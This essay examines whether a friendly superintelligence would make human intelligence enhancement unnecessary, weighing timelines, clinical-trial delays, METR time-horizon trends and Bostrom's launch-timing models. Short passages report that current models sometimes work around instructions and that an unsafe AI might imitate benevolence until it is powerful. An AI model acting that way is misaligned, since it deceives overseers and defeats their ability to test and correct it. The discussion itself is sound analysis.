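# Would a friendly superintelligence make human enhancement unnecessary?

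## The terms of the question and the ways people might be enhanced

People who expect AI to surpass human ability disagree about whether it still makes sense to work on making people smarter. One side says to wait, because a machine far more capable than any person, if it reliably acted for people's good, could cure the diseases and do the science that cleverer humans were wanted for. On this view, the effort now going into genetics or brain surgery would do more good if it went into building the machine correctly. This is the redundancy argument, which holds that a friendly superintelligence would make human enhancement unnecessary. The other side says to improve people first, so that they can keep up with the machine or are wise enough to build it without a catastrophe.

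*What Good is Superintelligent AI?* (2025) describes a bold form of waiting, in which people accept worse climate change now because the superintelligence they are hurrying to build will repair it later. The paper concludes that nobody's reasons for thinking such a machine is close are good enough to justify substantial risks for its sake. The software entrepreneur Jed McCaleb takes an equally bold position in favor of enhancement. His March 2023 essay *We have to Upgrade* concludes that there is "no good outcome (for us) without humans themselves also becoming super intelligent", and recommends work on brain implants as a neglected kind of AI safety.

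### Good's last invention and Vinge's other path

The case for waiting goes back to the British statistician I. J. Good, whose *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) held that human survival depends on building such a machine early. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one again, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be "the last invention that man need ever make", but only if it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and the argument that superintelligence would make human enhancement redundant depends on the same condition.

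In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) expected people to hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines and to stop needing to work. He thought the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings".

The other side still relies on a contrast that Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, drew between building AI and amplifying human intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers "wake up", large networks "wake up" along with their users, people become so closely linked to computers that they count as superhuman, or biologists improve the human brain. When people talk about superhuman minds, they usually mean an AI project.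 Vinge called the alternative "Intelligence Amplification" and concentrated on networks and interfaces. He thought it was very likely easier than AI, because the human brain already contains solutions to the hardest design problems.

Vinge had also hoped that enhancement would be safer than building AI, but he ended up unconvinced. An early reader of the paper pointed out that amplifying individuals creates "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have made people rivals, and Vinge suspected that a mind built from scratch might be kinder than an amplified human one. This is a problem for anyone who recommends enhancement simply as the cautious alternative to AI.

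### What the words cover

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly every field. Many later writers follow a definition of this kind that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), where he counted scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills among the fields. The chess computer Deep Blue does not qualify because it was good at only one thing. Corporations and the scientific community do not qualify either, because they are not single minds; nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". Bostrom's definition allows the mind to be made of any material, including cultured brain tissue. A sufficiently enhanced person would therefore count as a superintelligence, although nearly everyone in this dispute uses the word to mean a machine.

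A friendly superintelligence is one that reliably acts for people's good. The usual word today is "aligned". "Friendly" is an older term from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) applied it to AI systems that benefit humans and do not harm them, from the point where those systems can make real plans in the world to any level of ability beyond that. The term describes how a system acts and does not require it to have anything like a human instinct for friendship.

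"Aligned" can mean less than "friendly". Engineers might align a machine perfectly with the wishes of the company that owns it, and Bostrom warned that developers might build a superintelligence to serve only themselves or whoever commissioned it. Everyone else would have no reason to call that machine friendly or to give up on other ways of solving their problems.

Human enhancement means raising a person's abilities, here mainly mental ones, above the normal human range. Bringing a sick person back to normal is medicine. The distinction matters in practice. One commenter on McCaleb's essay, who had left a neuroscience doctorate, complained that academics put roadblocks in the way of biomedical research aimed at "enhancement-above-normal". Intelligence amplification is a looser term for making human minds more capable by any biological or technical means. Vinge's examples include a person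 with a PhD using a good 1993 workstation, who could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. Most people would not call that person enhanced, because the gain disappears without the workstation.

People might be enhanced in five main ways. In embryo selection, parents using IVF choose which embryo to implant by its polygenic score, which predicts a trait by adding up the small effects of many genetic variants. Gene editing changes the DNA in an embryo or in the cells of someone already born. Drugs change the chemistry of a person's existing brain, and surgery changes its tissue. A brain-computer interface reads signals from the brain, writes signals to it, or does both; existing ones let some paralysed people type and use a mouse. Uploading, or whole brain emulation, would mean scanning a brain and running a simulation of it that thinks and acts as the person did. Neuromorphic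 AI is not a form of human enhancement, because it copies principles from the brain without reproducing any particular person.

### Three meanings of "unnecessary"

Enhancement might be unnecessary as a tool, because AI would do the work that enhanced people would have done. It might be unnecessary as a research programme, because AI would develop the techniques instead of human scientists. Or enhancement itself might not be worth wanting, even if it were free, safe and available now.

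Suppose AI does all paid and scientific work. No lawyer or chemist would then need an implant that lets its owner remember everything they read or hear, so the implant would be unnecessary as a tool for work. Someone might still want it to remember every future conversation with an ageing parent. Human scientists might also still have to invent it, if the law barred AI from research on human brains.

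If the AI could instead design a perfect implant within a week of the first request, today's implant research would look like wasted effort, at least to people who can wait. But people may still need the implant for something they are unwilling to delegate, such as judging a ten-thousand-page plan that the AI has put to a public vote, or they may simply like having it.

Suppose perfect memory is miserable, so that nobody who understood it would want it for its own sake. A team of safety researchers working before any superintelligence exists might still get a memory implant, because their problem is too large to hold in ordinary human memory. They would need the implant as a tool, and humans would have to develop it.

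Even if AI can solve every problem, enhancement is not necessarily pointless, because what our tools can do doesn't settle what is worth wanting. The early writers on friendly superintelligence did not treat enhancement as pointless. Bostrom thought superintelligence might be the last invention humans need to make, and expected it to develop uploading quickly, along with much else. His paper also lists, among the benefits, the chance for people to vastly increase their own intellectual and emotional capabilities. Yudkowsky pictured a friendly AI offering every living person a choice between uploading and staying behind on Earth, and hoped for endless growth in intelligence for everyone. Vinge imagined a universe filled with "benevolent gods" and remarked that one of his wishes might be to become one of them. Three futurists are not a representative sample of humanity, but they show that someone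 can expect AI to take over enhancement research and still want to be enhanced.

The claim about tools also works in reverse. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025), a defence of human intelligence amplification by someone who works on it, argues that enhanced humans could make advanced AI unnecessary. If millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, people would have less motive and less excuse to gamble on a machine. If enhanced people and superintelligent machines are substitutes for each other, the choice of which to pursue depends on how soon each could arrive, what it would cost and how badly it could go wrong.

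### Three standards of "keeping pace"

People who want enhancement so that humans can keep pace with AI have at least three different standards for keeping pace. The simplest is equal ability, which means an enhanced person can do whatever AI can do, about as well and as fast. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* gives a flat "No" on this standard. The page is part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares.

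A lower standard is that people understand enough to direct AI. They could be much slower and less inventive than the machine, provided they could set its goals, follow what it proposes, and tell a good proposal from a bad one. The prospects are good in mathematics, where checking a proof is usually far easier than finding it, but may be worse in AI safety. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It*, argues that people currently have no way to check whether an AI's proposal for aligning a superintelligence is safe or would work. Enhancement might help people check such proposals even if it left them far behind the machine in every other respect.

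Enhancement could also mean gaining enough power to bargain with AI or whoever owns it. Bargaining power comes from holding something the other party needs or is afraid to lose, and intelligence is only one source of it. Vinge repeats the engineer Eric Drexler's remark that governments with sufficiently capable technology might decide they no longer need citizens. Those citizens would lose their leverage, even if they were as intelligent as before, because the government could get what it wanted without them.

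A person could meet one of these standards and fail the rest. Somebody with a hand on the power switch of a data centre has bargaining power, for a while, without understanding anything the machine does. Conversely, a generation of enhanced people, each the equal of an AI, could still find themselves hopelessly outnumbered. Bostrom points out that once one artificial mind exists, the next copy costs almost nothing beyond the hardware to run it, while a genetically enhanced child takes some twenty years to raise. (Uploads would share the machine's advantage here, which is part of their appeal.)

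If the superintelligence is friendly, people have much less need for equal ability and bargaining power as protection against it. They would still have reason to understand it, because they would want some way of knowing that it is friendly before they relied on it. They might also still need leverage over one another. McCaleb worries that even if people manage to control AI, awful people will go on doing awful things, with far more power than before.

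### Being smarter before superintelligence exists

Yudkowsky and Soares reject any hope of humans keeping pace with superintelligence in any sense, but they still recommend enhancing people soon, because smarter researchers might find a way out of the danger. They have in mind people one or two steps beyond Einstein or the mathematician John von Neumann, who might stop fooling themselves about which of their ideas will work. These researchers would not have to match a superintelligence. They would only have to work out how to build one that is truly aligned, while no unaligned one is running. Under the plan in *If Anyone Builds It*, the world first shuts down the AI companies, and the enhanced researchers then have many years, perhaps decades, to do this work.

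Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, separated the same two aims in his reply to McCaleb, *Comment on ‘We have to upgrade’* (Shulman, 2023). He agreed that enhancement could help with alignment if it came at scale before artificial general intelligence (AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities), but he doubted that much of it would come in time. He also argued that the available enhancements would help people keep up with AI for no more than a few weeks or months afterwards, because AI would go on improving while human brains stayed much the same. Any benefit would therefore have to come mainly from better decisions at the start.

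McCaleb's own essay conflates these aims. It concludes by calling for superintelligent humans, which is the standard of equal ability, but one of its premises is that people lack the wisdom to handle even the technology they have. A modest improvement might partly fix that. The essay estimated, with wide margins of error, that people would be able to upgrade themselves in 15 years but would lose control of AI in 6. On those estimates, upgrades would come too late for humans to match AI before losing control of it. Smaller gains in judgement could still matter if they arrived within the six years or if somebody found a way to delay the loss of control.

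## The argument that a friendly superintelligence would make enhancement redundant

The argument for waiting has four premises:

1. A superintelligence would do research far better than people can.
2. A friendly superintelligence would use that ability for people's good.
3. It will arrive before any strong form of human enhancement does.
4. People want enhancement mainly for what it would let them achieve.

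"Strong" here means able to produce minds beyond the best alive today. Coffee does not count.

If the first three premises are true, a machine will soon be able and willing to develop enhancement techniques faster than human scientists could. That is a reason not to spend a career developing them now, but it doesn't suggest that people will stop wanting them.

The conclusion that nobody will need enhancement depends on the fourth premise, that people want it mainly for results such as cures and discoveries, which the superintelligence would deliver anyway. Even with this premise, the conclusion doesn't follow, because "mainly" is too weak. If people want better minds mainly for the results, they also have other reasons, and those would remain after the superintelligence supplied the results.

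The modest conclusion, that people should not work on enhancement now, relies on two more assumptions. One is that waiting does little harm, although some people who would have benefited will die in the meantime. The other is that enhancement research doesn't affect whether the superintelligence is friendly. If smarter researchers would make a friendly superintelligence more likely, nobody can dismiss the research by assuming that one will arrive.

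### What a superintelligence would invent

Bostrom (2003) expected the first superintelligence to quickly develop uploading and any other technology people can already foresee, including ways to end ageing and disease and to finely control mood and motivation. His short essay *Superintelligence* (2009) also names "human enhancement technologies".

A superintelligence might even let people benefit from wiser judgement without becoming wiser themselves. Bostrom suggests that people who cannot decide between two futures could ask the machine to estimate how they would have judged them with better memory, more intelligence and a very long time to think. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) considers building something similar into the machine's goals, so that it would do what people would have told it to do if they knew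 everything it knows. People would have to trust the machine's estimate, though, because checking it might require the abilities they lack.

Bostrom still thought enhancement research was worthwhile. The 2009 essay recommends that people "vigorously" pursue better drugs, genetic selection and genetic engineering for the brain, as well as simpler measures like infant nutrition. It also says that human-level AI might take a couple of decades, many decades or centuries, and that nobody could know which. Someone that unsure of the date can't sensibly stop all other work and wait for AI to do it. Many people now expect human-level AI much sooner, which makes the case for waiting stronger than it was in 2009.

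### The 747 and the bird

Yudkowsky (2008) makes the best-known case that AI will come first, in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He was answering people who found AI frightening and preferred to scan individual humans into computers, upgrade them slowly until they were superintelligent, and let them deal with the problem. He asked whether this plan was possible before asking whether it was desirable, to avoid becoming attached to an option that did not exist.

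He first argues that a computer running a person's brain would need far more computing power than the brain has, because it must reproduce every accident of biology that affects the brain's processing. The scanning would probably require molecular nanotechnology, which builds things atom by atom, and anyone who had that could probably also build a desktop computer with more processing power than all living human brains together. In a footnote, he allows that better microscopes might be enough for the scanning. Researchers would also have had detailed pictures of working neural circuits for years before a scan was good enough to run.

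Running the scan only reproduces the original person. To make that person more intelligent, somebody has to understand how the brain's high-level functions produce intelligence, then change them without driving the person mad, even though brains did not evolve to be modified. Yudkowsky argued that by the time anyone could do this, the world would have vastly more computing power than it takes to build an AI, and probably far better cognitive science too. He thought it implausible that nobody would have built one by then.

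He compared the plan to getting a jumbo jet by enlarging a living bird. Enlarging a bird to the size of a 747 is harder than building the plane from scratch, which is already hard, and it still requires aerodynamics, because nobody can scale up a bird's power of flight without understanding how it flies. He thought it would be easier to finish the plane first and then have it "upgrade the bird".

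Events since 2008 have supported his conclusion that AI would come first more than they have supported his reasoning. Engineers did build very capable AI without scanning anyone's brain, but they also did it without the good cognitive science his argument relied on. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of text and other data, and nobody fully understands how the resulting systems work inside. That gives people more reason to be wary of letting such a system modify them.

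The argument is also about uploading, which Yudkowsky called a deliberately extreme case. Embryo selection, by contrast, requires no theory of how the brain works, only the genes and test scores of a great many people. Yudkowsky separately objected that milder enhancement is too weak to matter. If a technique raises an average person to an IQ of 140, the same money might be better spent on finding someone who is already extremely intelligent and giving them the problem. No stimulant will make anyone substantially smarter than Einstein. So any enhancement strong enough to help much with AI would arrive too late, after AI itself.

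I think of this as a good objection to pills, and a weaker one to any method that reaches large numbers of people.

Ten thousand first-rate researchers in a field can do things that ten cannot, even if none of them is better than today's best.

Genetic methods might eventually produce such numbers, but children take a long time to grow up. If AI able to take over the world arrives within a decade or two, brilliant children born today will still be children, or will barely have begun to contribute ideas. *FAQ*, a defence of reprogenetics (choosing or changing the genes of future children), calls this a very common objection.

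Yudkowsky did not tell people to abandon enhancement. He considered both fields at the start of his career and chose AI, mostly because he did not expect enhancement beyond the human range to arrive in time, and he wrote that he might switch jobs if somebody found an easier and safer technique. He opposed neglecting friendly AI in the hope that enhanced people would do it better, since that plan fails catastrophically if enhancement takes longer than AI. The same reasoning counts against abandoning enhancement to wait for AI, because that plan fails if AI takes longer. That failure would be much milder, a loss of decades of progress rather than of the human species, but it is also fairly cheap to avoid, because the world can pay geneticists and AI researchers at the same time.

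Whether superintelligence arrives before human enhancement also depends on what governments do. By 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares wanted governments to halt AI development, partly so that enhanced people could come first. If governments agreed, their decision would make the premise that AI arrives first false.

### Proofs and clinical trials

The premise that AI will do research far better than people already looks strong in mathematics. During 2026, AI systems proved conjectures that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and a proof-checking program can confirm such proofs however strange their reasoning is. But testing a treatment meant to improve memory requires giving it to living people and watching them, perhaps for a long time, because it might cause psychosis in the third year or dementia in the thirtieth.

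Dario Amodei's 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* gives a careful, optimistic forecast for biology. Amodei runs the AI company Anthropic and used to work in biology and neuroscience. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for weeks at a time, and runs as millions of copies at ten to a hundred times human speed. He guesses that it would make the next 50 to 100 years of biological progress in 5 to 10 years.

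Amodei thinks more than half of all progress in biology comes from about one major discovery a year, usually a new way of measuring or altering living things. Many of these discoveries could have been made earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, a bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes. More talented researchers would have noticed sooner, so Amodei expects AI to make such discoveries at least ten times as fast.

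He does not expect a hundred years of progress in one year. Cells and animals grow at their own speed, one experiment often depends on the result of another, and no amount of intelligence makes up for missing data. In Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter, a fast AI that can solve protein folding has working nanotechnology about a week later. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, made enormous progress on protein folding and won its creators a Nobel Prize, but nanotechnology did not follow within a week. Yudkowsky was describing a general intelligence that thinks a million times faster than a human, which AlphaFold is not, and he presented the week as something he had imagined. Still, people who expect biology to advance that quickly are relying on a scenario, while the delays are familiar to anyone who has worked in a laboratory.

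Amodei thinks trials are slow largely because most drugs barely work, so researchers need huge studies to detect any benefit. A drug with a dramatic effect gets through faster. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID in nine months, and he thinks a timeline of about a year from start to finish could become normal. He repeated the one-year figure in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, and Ruxandra Teslo objected in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* that a lack of intelligence is rarely the biggest barrier to progress today.

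For enhancement, Teslo's side has the stronger argument, because rare harms take longer to detect than large benefits. If 3,000 volunteers take a memory drug and none of them has a psychotic episode, researchers can be about 95% confident only that the true rate is below one in a thousand. A dying cancer patient might accept a much higher risk than that, but a healthy person would be risking a brain that already works. Adding volunteers won't reveal a harm that takes twenty years to appear, and researchers can't measure how a genetic change affects adult intelligence until the children who carry it grow up.

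AI might get around some of this with better animal models or simulations, as Amodei hopes. But a simulation good enough to predict whether a treatment leaves somebody sane might have to be close to an uploaded person, and Amodei thinks uploading would probably take longer than the 5 to 10 years he considers, even with powerful AI.

Friendliness would also slow the research. Amodei points out that an aligned AI would not want to break laws or harm people to get its results. It would have to ask for volunteers to test brain modifications, while a superintelligence that didn't care about its subjects could test them on thousands of unwilling people at once.

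The argument for waiting is strong against a human research programme that needs eighty more years, since even a slow superintelligence would overtake it. It is much weaker against work that people could finish in five years, and may be weakest against gathering data. If researchers begin a twenty-year study of a brain treatment now, a superintelligence that arrives in ten years will have ten years of results it could not have produced by thinking. By Amodei's own account, data becomes more valuable as intelligence becomes plentiful, so the prospect of AI makes this kind of enhancement research more worthwhile.

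### What "if friendly" has to cover

An unfriendly superintelligence would be just as good at research as a friendly one and could arrive just as early. If the argument is wrong only about friendliness, enhancement research would therefore be too late rather than unnecessary.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that superintelligence arrives before strong enhancement, and that it is equally likely to be friendly or unfriendly. Enhancement research then has a 40% chance of being made redundant by a friendly superintelligence, a 40% chance of being lost along with everything else to an unfriendly one, and a 20% chance of producing its ordinary benefits. An 80% chance of wasted effort could be a reasonable ground for doing something else, but redundancy accounts for only half of it. And if the research could raise the chance of friendliness from 50% to 51%, that increase could easily be worth more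 than all the ordinary benefits.

To count as friendly, a superintelligence must also serve more people than its owners and avoid what Bostrom called a false utopia, a state that people would now judge desirable but in which they have permanently lost something essential to a good life. It can't simply keep its makers' values either. Yudkowsky and colleagues noted that an AI with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery.

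A superintelligence that was made friendly might stay friendly, which is some comfort. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people killed. Yudkowsky and colleagues expected an AI to protect most goals in the same way, provided it can correctly foresee what its changes to itself will do. But it would also protect a bad goal, so its makers may have to get the goal right at the start.

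It would also be hard to tell whether a superintelligence was friendly. Current models follow their instructions most of the time but sometimes work around them, which is a poor basis for trusting a far more capable successor with everything. Even perfect behaviour would be weak evidence. Yudkowsky and colleagues warned that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was powerful, since people would otherwise destroy it.

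Even honest safety tests provide limited evidence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) models a test in which a system's chance of failing equals its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stays at 20%, the system has about a one-in-three chance of passing five tests in a row. At 10%, the chance is nearly 60%. Five passes are therefore weak evidence that the risk is 10% rather than 20%, although requiring them would rule out most systems that were very likely to kill everyone.

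In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, whose company is trying to build powerful AI, calls it "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to wield the power it would bring. Anyone who gives up on enhancement because they expect a friendly superintelligence is betting that these systems are mature enough.

### People who will die first

Even if a friendly superintelligence is certain to come, some people will not live to see it. About 62 million people die each year. If a 75-year-old woman who wants a better memory has ten years left to live, a perfect implant that arrives in fifteen years will not help her.

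Her case supports some kinds of enhancement research much better than others. A drug might reach her in time, but embryo selection and uploading won't. Most people who will die in the next decade need medicine, and greater intelligence would not save them.

In a 2026 paper, Bostrom cites these deaths as a reason to build superintelligence sooner. He compares building it to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. In his simplest model, the average living person has 40 more years to live without superintelligence. With it, medicine keeps everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which raises remaining life expectancy to about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence now has a probability x of killing everyone, it still raises life expectancy as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%.

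That figure depends almost entirely on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the highest risk at which launching it would still raise life expectancy would be 33%. The model also assumes that the medicine is available at launch. If trials and manufacturing took ten years, the threshold would fall only to about 96%, but about 22% of the people alive at launch would die before the treatment reached them. Bostrom does not expect AI just short of the human level to cut death rates quickly, because new treatments have to go through trials and then reach the whole world.

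A second model allows people to wait while safety research reduces the risk. The best time to launch, counted in years from now, is

t* = (1/r) × ln[ p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁) ]

where p₀ is the risk of catastrophe today, r is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch (1/40 and 1/1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the model recommends launching at once. With a starting risk of 50% that falls by a tenth each year, the best delay is a little over nine years. The risk at launch is then about 19%, and about a fifth of the people alive today have died waiting. With a starting risk of 20%, the best delay is only eight months.

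These results count only the interests of people who already exist, so they leave out future generations, who would lose everything in an extinction but little from a delay. The model also averages over people, so a 97% chance that everyone dies counts the same as the certain death of 97% of humanity, with long lives for the rest. Bostrom then adds discounting of the future and risk aversion, which lengthen the best delay in the basic case, but the delays mostly stay short.

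Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, read *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* as mostly favouring a rush to superintelligence, a position he called abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he is 65. A critic in the paper's online discussion complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems and that people would quote it in favour of acceleration anyway. Bostrom replied that he was examining one component of a plausible ethical view and would not defend it as the correct view overall.

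Even on its own terms, the paper gives a reason to do biomedical research before superintelligence arrives. Suppose everyone became confident that deaths from ageing would fall by 90% within five years, without any help from advanced AI. Bostrom thinks it might then make sense to delay launching superintelligence for 50 years, because most people alive today could expect to survive the wait, with a lower total risk of death than they would face over ten years at present rates. The research would be useful even if a superintelligence could have done it much faster, because it would allow 50 more years to make the superintelligence safe.

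## What keeping pace with AI would require

Some people who doubt that a superintelligence will be friendly want human minds to improve along with the machines, so that nobody has to depend on a machine's goodwill. The best-known supporters of this idea are the physicist Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk, whose company Neuralink makes brain implants.

### What Hawking, Musk and McCaleb asked for

Hawking's proposal for genetic engineering was more conditional than many people think. In September 2001 the German magazine *Focus* published an interview with him, and newspapers reported that he wanted humans to re-engineer their DNA before computers overtook them. *The Independent* presented genetic engineering as his way to keep pace, with wiring computers to brains as an alternative. *Physicist Warns Humans About A.I* (2001), a news report from Berlin, quotes him as saying that "we should follow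 this road" if biological systems are to remain superior to electronic ones.

KurzweilAI.net then asked Hawking for his original English, and Angelica (2001) published it in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*, two weeks after the interview. *Focus* had asked him whether robots or a genetically engineered super-race was more likely to succeed humanity. He answered that genetic engineering would improve people slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change, while computers double their speed and memory every 18 months. He said the urgent task was to connect brains directly to computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence. Angelica blamed the misquotation on translation into German and back. The Oxford Martin School's *Hawking warns on rise of the machines* reports that Hawking later made the same comparison to the *Financial Times*, which suggests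 that the corrected version is accurate.

Hawking's famous call for genetic engineering was mostly a mistranslation, and his actual remarks contain a strong objection to the idea. By his figures, computers double in power 12 times while one enhanced child grows up, making them about 4,000 times as powerful.

Musk proposes keeping pace with AI through implants. In a 2018 interview, he pointed out that once *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it pushed them into small habitats and zoos. Axios' *Elon Musk* quotes his remedy, a "symbiosis" with AI that would spread intelligence widely enough to prevent a monopoly. Axios' *Elon Musk's plan to merge with AI* (2019) describes Neuralink's medical work as a step toward this symbiosis. In April 2026, testifying in his lawsuit against Sam Altman of OpenAI, Musk again described Neuralink's goal as "AI safety" through "AI-human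 symbiosis" (Fortune, 2026).

AI may surpass humans before healthy people can get Neuralink's implants. In the same testimony, according to ABC News, Musk said AI would be smarter than any human as soon as 2027. Neuralink had 21 trial participants in January 2026, and IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Calls Neuralink 'Jesus-Level Technology'* gives 2030 as the year when healthy people might start to get its implants. Even then, an implant that lets people move a cursor by thinking does not make them more intelligent.

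McCaleb was more open about this problem in *We have to Upgrade*, where he expected people to lose control of AI about nine years before they could upgrade themselves. He wanted people to delay that loss of control and develop upgrades sooner, and hoped that AI would speed up the research. One commenter gave upgrades within 15 years almost no chance, arguing that even a prototype that already worked in chimpanzees would take about that long to adapt and test for humans. The commenter could imagine upgrades within 30 years, but mostly if somebody had already built a superintelligence and survived. In that case, people would no longer need the upgrades to keep pace.

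Enhancement can keep people level with AI only if human abilities improve as fast as AI's do. The improvements also have to be repeatable, because AI would pull ahead again after a single upgrade. If a person and a machine work as a pair, the person must keep contributing something the machine could not do as well alone.

### AI progress during one pregnancy

To measure AI progress, METR, an organization that tests AI models, times skilled people on a large set of mostly software tasks and gives the same tasks to a model. The model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes people, at which the model succeeds half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached about 27 hours.

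If a couple conceived a genetically enhanced child today, AI's time horizon would double 2.5 times in the nine months before the birth. It would grow by a factor of about 5.7, from 27 hours to about 153, which is nearly a month of full-time work.

Extending this calculation to the child's eighteenth birthday makes no sense. Another 60 doublings would give a time horizon of quadrillions of years, and no task takes that long. Long before then, either the trend will end or the measure will become meaningless.

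A 5.7-fold increase over nine months in the length of tasks AI can complete doesn't make it 5.7 times as intelligent, and nobody can convert that increase into IQ points. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that AI has almost as little trouble with tasks that take people 30 minutes as with tasks that take them two minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

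The horizon also depends heavily on the kind of task. In a January note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) put horizons for visual computer use at 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software, and one 2025 model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Nor does a 27-hour horizon mean that people can hand over every task shorter than 27 hours, because success half the time is useless for work that is hard to check and has to go right 98% of the time.

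Judgement is harder for AI than coding. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models are easiest to train on work that a computer can mark, and most of METR's older tasks are of that kind.

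The growth rate behind the pregnancy example seems solid for the tasks METR uses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people in several ways, and the doubling time never changed by as much as 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of two or more. The trend may be less reliable for real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task lengths estimated from METR's trend with figures from inside AI companies, using tasks that AI completes 80% of the time. The estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

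A fixed gap of 33 times is only about five doublings. If AI performance on real work improved at the rate METR measures, it would reach the trend's current level in about 18 months. The more serious problem is that the gap has been widening. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months of data from one company can't settle the matter, but they are a good reason to work the example with slower trends as well.

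### How long an enhancement would last

A simple formula shows where Shulman's figure of a few weeks or months could come from. If people and AI start level, and an enhancement lets people handle tasks g times as long, then AI catches up after

t = T × log₂ g

where T is AI's doubling time. If a drug let people handle tasks twice as long, they would stay level for one doubling, or 3.6 months at the current rate. A gain of a quarter would last about five weeks.

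The table shows what happens at slower rates. The two middle rows use older estimates from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last row is hypothetical and shows how much AI progress would have to slow for a tenfold human gain to last 18 years.

| AI's doubling time | AI's growth during a nine-month pregnancy | Time before AI cancels a tenfold human gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months (November 2026) | 5.7 times | 1 year |
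| 131 days (models since 2023) | 4.3 times | 14 months |
| 196 days (2019 to 2025) | 2.6 times | 21 months |
| 5.4 years (hypothetical) | 1.1 times | 18 years |

Human enhancement would therefore still fall behind if AI returned to its old trend. Even a tenfold gain, far more than any existing treatment could produce, would be gone in under two years. AI would have to improve about 18 times more slowly than it does now for an enhanced newborn to grow up with the advantage intact. *METR Time Horizons* forecast in early 2026 that growth, then about tenfold a year, would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, but there is little sign of this in METR's figures, since a doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

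The formula favors enhancement because it assumes that people start level with AI. In fields where AI is already ahead, a small human gain would not let people keep pace even briefly.

People could keep extending their lead if they could enhance themselves repeatedly. Genetic changes to embryos allow one round per generation, so three rounds would take about 75 years. Each round would also be an experiment on children, whereas a company can delete an AI model that turns out badly. In *Response to Stephen Hawking*, Kurzweil (2001) called genetic engineering through births "absurdly slow" as a way to keep up with AI. He didn't think altering adults' genes would be enough either, because a DNA-based brain would still be slow and limited in capacity compared with what electronics could become.

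AI has started to speed up its own improvement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of this. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's main conclusion is that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own research work is probably responsible for most of the increase. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, noted that a naive extrapolation in which the acceleration compounds gives superintelligence within a year.

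Enhanced people could speed up enhancement research in the same way, since a smarter generation of biologists might find better techniques, but they would first have to grow up and complete their training.

### The human half of the pair

Implants look more promising here, because a surgeon can implant a device once and engineers can keep upgrading the computer it connects to. But these upgrades all improve the computer. As Shulman pointed out, a cyborg, or person with machine parts, would therefore end up as basically an AI system.

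Suppose a person and an AI start by contributing equally to their joint work, and the total is the sum of their contributions. If the AI's contribution doubles every 3.6 months while the person's stays constant, the person provides about 9% of the total after one year and 1% after two.

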